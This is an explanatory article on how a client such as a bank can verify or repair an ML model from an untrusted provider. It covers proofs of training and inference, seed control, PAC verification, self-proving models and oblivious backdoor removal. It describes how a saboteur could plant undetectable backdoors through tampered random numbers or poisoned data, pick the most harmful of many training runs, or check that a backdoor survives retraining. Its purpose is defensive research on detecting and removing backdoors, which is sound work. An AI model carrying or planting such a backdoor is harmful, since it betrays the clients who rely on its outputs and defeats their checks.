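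Cryptographic proofs have barely reached customers. The start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding. It described its results as alpha-stage and limited to 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Infobae reports that Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second but has not published its code. Anthropic has released FlashProve as an unmaintained research project, and Ticong found no announced plan to use it in Anthropic's commercial Claude services.

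### Correct computation on bad inputs

A valid proof or a genuine attestation shows that particular code ran on particular inputs, but not that the code and inputs were harmless. A model that Snoogle had trained on poisoned data, following the agreed procedure exactly, would pass either check, as it would pass a replay, unless the bank supplied a clean file and compared fingerprints.

Random numbers are an easily overlooked input. In the random-features backdoor described earlier, Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers in the fixed first layer. A proof of training shows only that Snoogle computed the weights correctly from those numbers, so the proof can be valid even though the model contains the backdoor.

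Publishing the numbers doesn't help, because in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues they look like honestly drawn random numbers to anyone without the key. The bank therefore has to control how the numbers are produced.

The simplest way is for the bank to choose a random seed and have a standard public algorithm expand it into every random number used in training. These numbers determine the starting weights, any fixed layers and the order of the examples, so a seed like VeriML's, which is used only to select the examples, would not be enough. The bank can run the same algorithm and compare the results with the numbers that Snoogle committed to. It should reveal the seed only after Snoogle has committed to the code and any data it contributes, so that Snoogle cannot adapt them to the random numbers.

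If Snoogle doesn't want the bank to control the seed alone, the two can choose it together:

1. The bank picks a secret number and sends Snoogle a commitment to it.
2. Snoogle replies with a number of its own.
3. The bank reveals its number, Snoogle checks it against the commitment, and they add the two together, wrapping around at a fixed maximum.

The result is random if either of them chose honestly, because neither knew the other's number when choosing. The bank could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the total, so the contract should penalise refusal.

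With trusted hardware, the sealed software could take its random numbers from the chip instead. Snoogle couldn't alter those numbers, but it might restart the training 1,000 times and deliver the model that refused the largest number of good borrowers. If the seed is fixed in advance, Snoogle has only one run to deliver.

The same problem arises when a hosted model picks its tokens at random. A provider that chose the seed could run the right model with many seeds and send the answer it liked best, and that answer would still pass a check of the computation. In Sable, the seed depends on a number supplied by the client, so each request has only one correct reply.

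A client's seed can't undo choices the provider made before the contract. If Snoogle fine-tunes its own base model for the bank, it drew that model's starting weights long before the bank chose a seed. To rule out a backdoor planted then, the bank would need a proof that also covered the base model's training, but proving even a few thousand steps of fine-tuning now takes days or weeks.

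## Verifying or repairing the model itself

Suppose Snoogle's loan classifier gets 90% of the bank's held-out applications right. The bank can trust that figure, but it can't tell whether a better provider would have reached 97%. A proof of training doesn't rule this out, because correct training can still produce a poor model. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) instead ask the provider to prove that no classifier of the same kind would do much better.

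### What the provider has to prove

This approach is called PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. The client and the provider agree on a class H of classifiers, such as all possible settings of the weights in one architecture. Let L(h) be the share of the whole population of applications that classifier h gets wrong, and L(H) the lowest error that any classifier in H can reach. The client chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, exchanges messages with the provider, and then either accepts a classifier or rejects the provider's claim.

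The protocol must meet two conditions, whatever the population looks like:

- with an honest provider, Pr[the client accepts an h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ;
- with any provider, Pr[the client accepts an h with L(h) > L(H) + ε] ≤ δ.

The second condition covers providers with unlimited computing power. The protocol is useful only if the client needs less or cheaper data than it would need to train a classifier itself.

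If the bank already knew that some classifier in H made almost no mistakes, an ordinary test set of about 1/ε² examples would be enough, however complicated H was. In lending, nobody knows the lowest possible error, so an error of 15% might be excellent or poor. To tell which, the bank needs evidence about all the classifiers in H that it has not been shown.

### A certificate for a cut-off

For simple classes, the provider can supply this evidence in a short message. Suppose H contains only rules that approve applicants whose credit score reaches some cut-off. Snoogle proposes a cut-off of 600 and makes two claims about the population:

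- 5% are applicants who score below 600 but would repay;
- 5% are applicants who score 600 or more but would default.

The rule gets both groups wrong, so its error is 10%. A higher cut-off would still refuse everyone in the first group, and a lower one would still approve everyone in the second, so every cut-off is wrong at least 5% of the time. The bank now knows that no rule of this kind is 97% accurate, although a 95% accurate one might exist.

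The bank checks the claims by counting both groups in its own labelled data. With about 1,800 examples, it can estimate a 5% share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If Snoogle proposed a bad cut-off, the groups would be unequal. With groups of 1% and 20%, for example, the rule would be wrong 21% of the time. The bank could infer from the smaller group only that every cut-off is wrong at least 1% of the time, so it would reject Snoogle's cut-off.

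When the groups are equal, the proposed rule has at most twice the lowest possible error. This guarantee is weaker than the definition above, which allows a gap of only ε.

A single cut-off takes few examples to learn, so the certificate saves little data. Certificates save more when there are many cut-offs, such as one for each of d = 10,000 postcodes. Learning them all takes a number of examples proportional to d. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues proved that a client with a certificate for each cut-off needs only about √d examples, for a fixed tolerance and ignoring logarithmic factors.

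The client needs less data because it tests the provider's list of claims as a whole instead of measuring each one. Suppose Snoogle claims that the errors are spread evenly over 10,000 groups. If so, about 50 pairs in a random sample of 1,000 errors should fall in the same group. If the errors were confined to half of the groups, about 100 pairs would. The bank would notice the difference even though its sample contained no errors from about 90% of the groups.

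### How much data the client saves

Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a class by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. For the postcode rules, d is the number of cut-offs. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) presents a later version of the protocol, from Shafer's work with Saachi Mutreja, that meets the stricter definition. The provider sends a simplified description of the whole population, and the client tests it with about √d/ε^2.5 examples, compared with about d/ε² for learning.

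With d = 10,000 and a tolerance of one percentage point, these formulas give 10 million examples for checking and 100 million for learning. They leave out constant factors, so only the comparison means much. Checking needs a tenth as many examples as learning here, rather than the hundredth that √d alone would suggest, because the number needed for checking grows faster as the tolerance shrinks.

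Mutreja and Shafer also proved that in any such protocol, for any class, a client needs at least about √d/ε² examples to get a guarantee that holds for every possible population.

For some classes, checking a classifier takes almost as many examples as learning one. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues constructed such a class with about d² types of input, in which every classifier labels exactly half of the types 0. In lending, each classifier would refuse half of the types of applicant. If every applicant would repay, the best classifier is the one that refuses the types who apply least often. To confirm that Snoogle has found it, the bank needs about d examples to learn enough about how common the types are. Learning the best classifier takes about the same number, apart from a logarithmic factor. The result holds however much data the provider has, if the client insists on a classifier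 from the class and on the stricter definition.

### Checking with a cheaper kind of data

A client may also save effort by using data that is easier to obtain. Some rules are easy to learn for someone who can choose any input and get its label, but are thought to be infeasible to learn from random examples.

In one such problem, each input is a list of yes-or-no answers. The true rule combines a few patterns, each of which depends on whether the number of yeses among certain questions is odd or even. With 40 questions, there are about a trillion possible patterns. A client that knew which ones mattered could estimate their weights from random examples. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find the relevant patterns, but it requires labels for inputs it selects.

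In the protocol, the client runs the algorithm and has the provider label the chosen inputs. The client secretly mixes in some inputs from its own random examples, whose labels it already knows, and rejects if the provider gets any of these wrong. If the provider lied about a tenth of the labels, the client would catch it 99% of the time with 44 random hidden checks. The algorithm tolerates a few lies. If the provider adds patterns that don't matter, the client will find their weights close to zero.

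This protocol assumes that every combination of answers is equally likely and that the labels contain no errors. Neither is true of loan applications.

### How far this is from real networks

Later researchers have mostly extended the theory. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), by Tom Gur and co-workers, provides general tools and protocols for more classes of yes-or-no functions. According to Shafer, these include juntas, which depend on only a few of their inputs, and AC0, a class of shallow logical circuits. He also cites work from 2024 on checking quantum learners with ordinary computers, and work from 2025 on checking strategies in games. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to a form of identity testing, the kind of test the bank applied to Snoogle's list of errors.

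None of these protocols covers the neural networks that companies sell. One difficulty is the amount of labelled data required. For common kinds of network, d is at least roughly the number of weights, so under the lower bound a modest classifier with a million weights and a tolerance of one percentage point would need on the order of 10 million labelled examples, far more than the 100,000 past applications in the earlier example. Real networks often learn from much less data than worst-case theory suggests, so a protocol designed for realistic populations might need less too, but nobody has yet shown how to build one.

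Even a working protocol wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because rare triggers hardly affect a classifier's average error.

### Models that prove each answer

A model's average accuracy doesn't assure the client that any particular answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to give a proof along with each answer. The client runs a simple checking program, which may query the model several times before accepting or rejecting the answer.

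For every question, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer must be at most s, whatever model it interacts with. A model is β-self-proving if, averaged over typical questions, it gives an answer and convinces the checker with probability at least β. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

Amit and colleagues tested this on a simple arithmetic task. A small network with 6.7 million weights had to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The model proves it by supplying two more numbers, −1 and 3, because

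(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The checker confirms this sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. If the model claimed 12, the checker would find that 12 doesn't divide 30. If the model claimed 3, no pair of whole numbers would make the sum equal 3. This checker never accepts a wrong answer, so s is zero.

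The researchers trained the network to imitate records of successful proofs. In one version, they added the intermediate steps of the calculation.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Records of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Records with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Without the intermediate steps, the checker rejected about 40% of the answers, although only 1.2% of all answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were right. A client that used only proved answers would have avoided every error but discarded many correct answers it had paid for. The intermediate steps reduced the rejections to 3.3% but led to slightly more wrong answers than the ordinary network gave.

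*Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) presents a theorem that this kind of training succeeds given enough records. The theorem assumes that the training objective is concave, meaning roughly that it has a single peak. Ordinary neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works than the theorem is.

In another method, the model generates attempts and learns from those the checker accepts. Amit and colleagues describe the now widespread practice of training language models with verifiable rewards as an implementation of this idea. Paradise says this counts as adoption, "sort of". Developers may use the checker only during training, and the client then still receives an answer without a proof.

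The provider's honesty matters much less to a client that receives proofs. If a trigger makes the model give a wrong answer, the checker will very probably reject it, so a saboteur can do little more than make the model fail to answer. But when a question has many acceptable answers, the saboteur can still pick the one that best serves its own interests.

The main obstacle is that someone must write a checker for the task. In principle, efficient checkers exist for many well-defined problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. They suit mathematics and programs with an exact specification. Whether an applicant will repay a loan isn't such a question, because the answer depends on future events. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the checker as well, but then the guarantee depends on how well the checker has learned to check.

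### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank's classifier may contain a backdoor that nobody can detect, but it may still be possible to remove the backdoor's effect. The researcher Or Zamir, who helped discover undetectable backdoors, compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) begins with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the remainder after division by n. Suppose n is 100, so the program keeps the last two digits, and it is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, the client picks a random number, say 68. The client asks for 37 + 68, which gives 05, and for 45 − 68, which gives 77. It then asks for 05 + 77 and gets the right answer, 82, without ever asking for 37 + 45.

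If each of the three results has an 85% chance of being right, the final answer is right at least 61% of the time. The client can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer. After 101 rounds, the chance that this answer is wrong is about 1%.

A saboteur would choose where to place its errors, and might corrupt every sum that includes 37. The client therefore needs questions that each look like an ordinary random input when seen alone. Because the model is accurate on average, most of its answers to these questions will then be good.

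The researchers found such questions for linear functions. Suppose that the expected loss on a loan is a weighted sum of the applicant's details, plotted as a point in space. The client proceeds as follows:

1. It picks two random points on a straight line with the real applicant, using a method that makes each of them look like a random applicant.
2. It asks the model about these two points and extends the line to the real applicant. If they are 6 and 9 units away and the model answers $130 and $145, the prediction rises by $5 per unit, so the answer for the applicant is $100.
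3. It repeats this with new points and takes the median, so that a few bad answers have little effect.

If the model is badly wrong on 5% of inputs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a bad answer. The chance that most of 15 pairs contain one is then about 1 in 30,000. The number of questions doesn't depend on how many details each application contains.

This defence also works against a backdoor that targets a particular person. Randomized smoothing, a more common defence, queries the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. It helps against adversarial examples, but a saboteur can corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs near a chosen one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model mostly at points far from the input.

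Their definition of a successful repair requires the repaired model to behave essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the provider delivered. It doesn't mention triggers. Snoogle's choice among the accurate models therefore has almost no influence on the result, wherever and however Snoogle hid a backdoor.

### What the client must know

The client does not need access to the weights, and it can check the model's average accuracy with a test set. But it must know what kind of function is involved and how the inputs are distributed. The proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no secure repair can work for every population, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

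The repair also magnifies small errors. For a linear function of n numbers, the basic guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of up to 20n. If applications contain ten numbers and the model is usually accurate to within $1, the repaired answers may be off by up to $200, and a saboteur can control where in that range they fall. A refined version uses some clean labelled examples to remove systematic bias, provided that the noise in the true labels is not adversarial.

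Linear functions are so easy to learn that the bank would hardly need Snoogle. The method extends to polynomials, which are harder to learn, by using more points on each line, but it then multiplies the errors by roughly (nd²)^d, where d is now the polynomial's degree. For n = 100 inputs and degree 3, that factor is about 700 million, so few models are accurate enough for the method to work.

For some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, the client can build a new model by running the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the delivered model to find the patterns that matter, then estimating their weights from its own clean data. For trees with n inputs and a depth of about log₂ n questions, this is much faster than any known way of learning from random examples. But the delivered model's error must be no more than about 1/n², or one in 10,000 for 100 inputs. Snoogle's classifier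 has a 10% error, which is far too high for this method.

The proofs assume the model is a fixed function, which is a better fit for a delivered model than a hosted one. A host that saw many pairs of queries could work out the real applicant from the point where the lines cross and change its answers accordingly.

### Retraining on clean data

Retraining is the practical way to try to remove a backdoor without finding it. The bank takes the delivered weights and continues training them on its own clean applications. This requires no assumptions about the true function, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will be removed. Clean data contains no triggers, so the training doesn't directly teach the model to ignore them, and the backdoor fades only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

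In the experiments described earlier, retraining weakened the backdoor in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector but did not remove it. They retrained only the final layers, so retraining the whole model might have removed more of it. The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted faded slowly, and the signature-based backdoor would probably not fade at all.

The bank can't apply survival rates from these results to its own model. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could measure how much of each backdoor was left. The bank can measure only accuracy on clean applications, which may improve while the backdoor stays intact. Before delivering the model, a saboteur that expects retraining can also test whether its backdoor survives.

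A more thorough option is to train a new network from random weights on the delivered model's answers to ordinary applications. This should remove the signature-based backdoor, because those answers contain no information about the signature check. The bank needs no labels, but it has to pay for a training run, and the copy may be less accurate than the original. The copy will also inherit any sabotage that affects ordinary applications, such as a tendency to refuse good borrowers.

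With enough clean labelled data, the bank could avoid verifying or repairing Snoogle's model by training its own from scratch, but it hired Snoogle to do that training.
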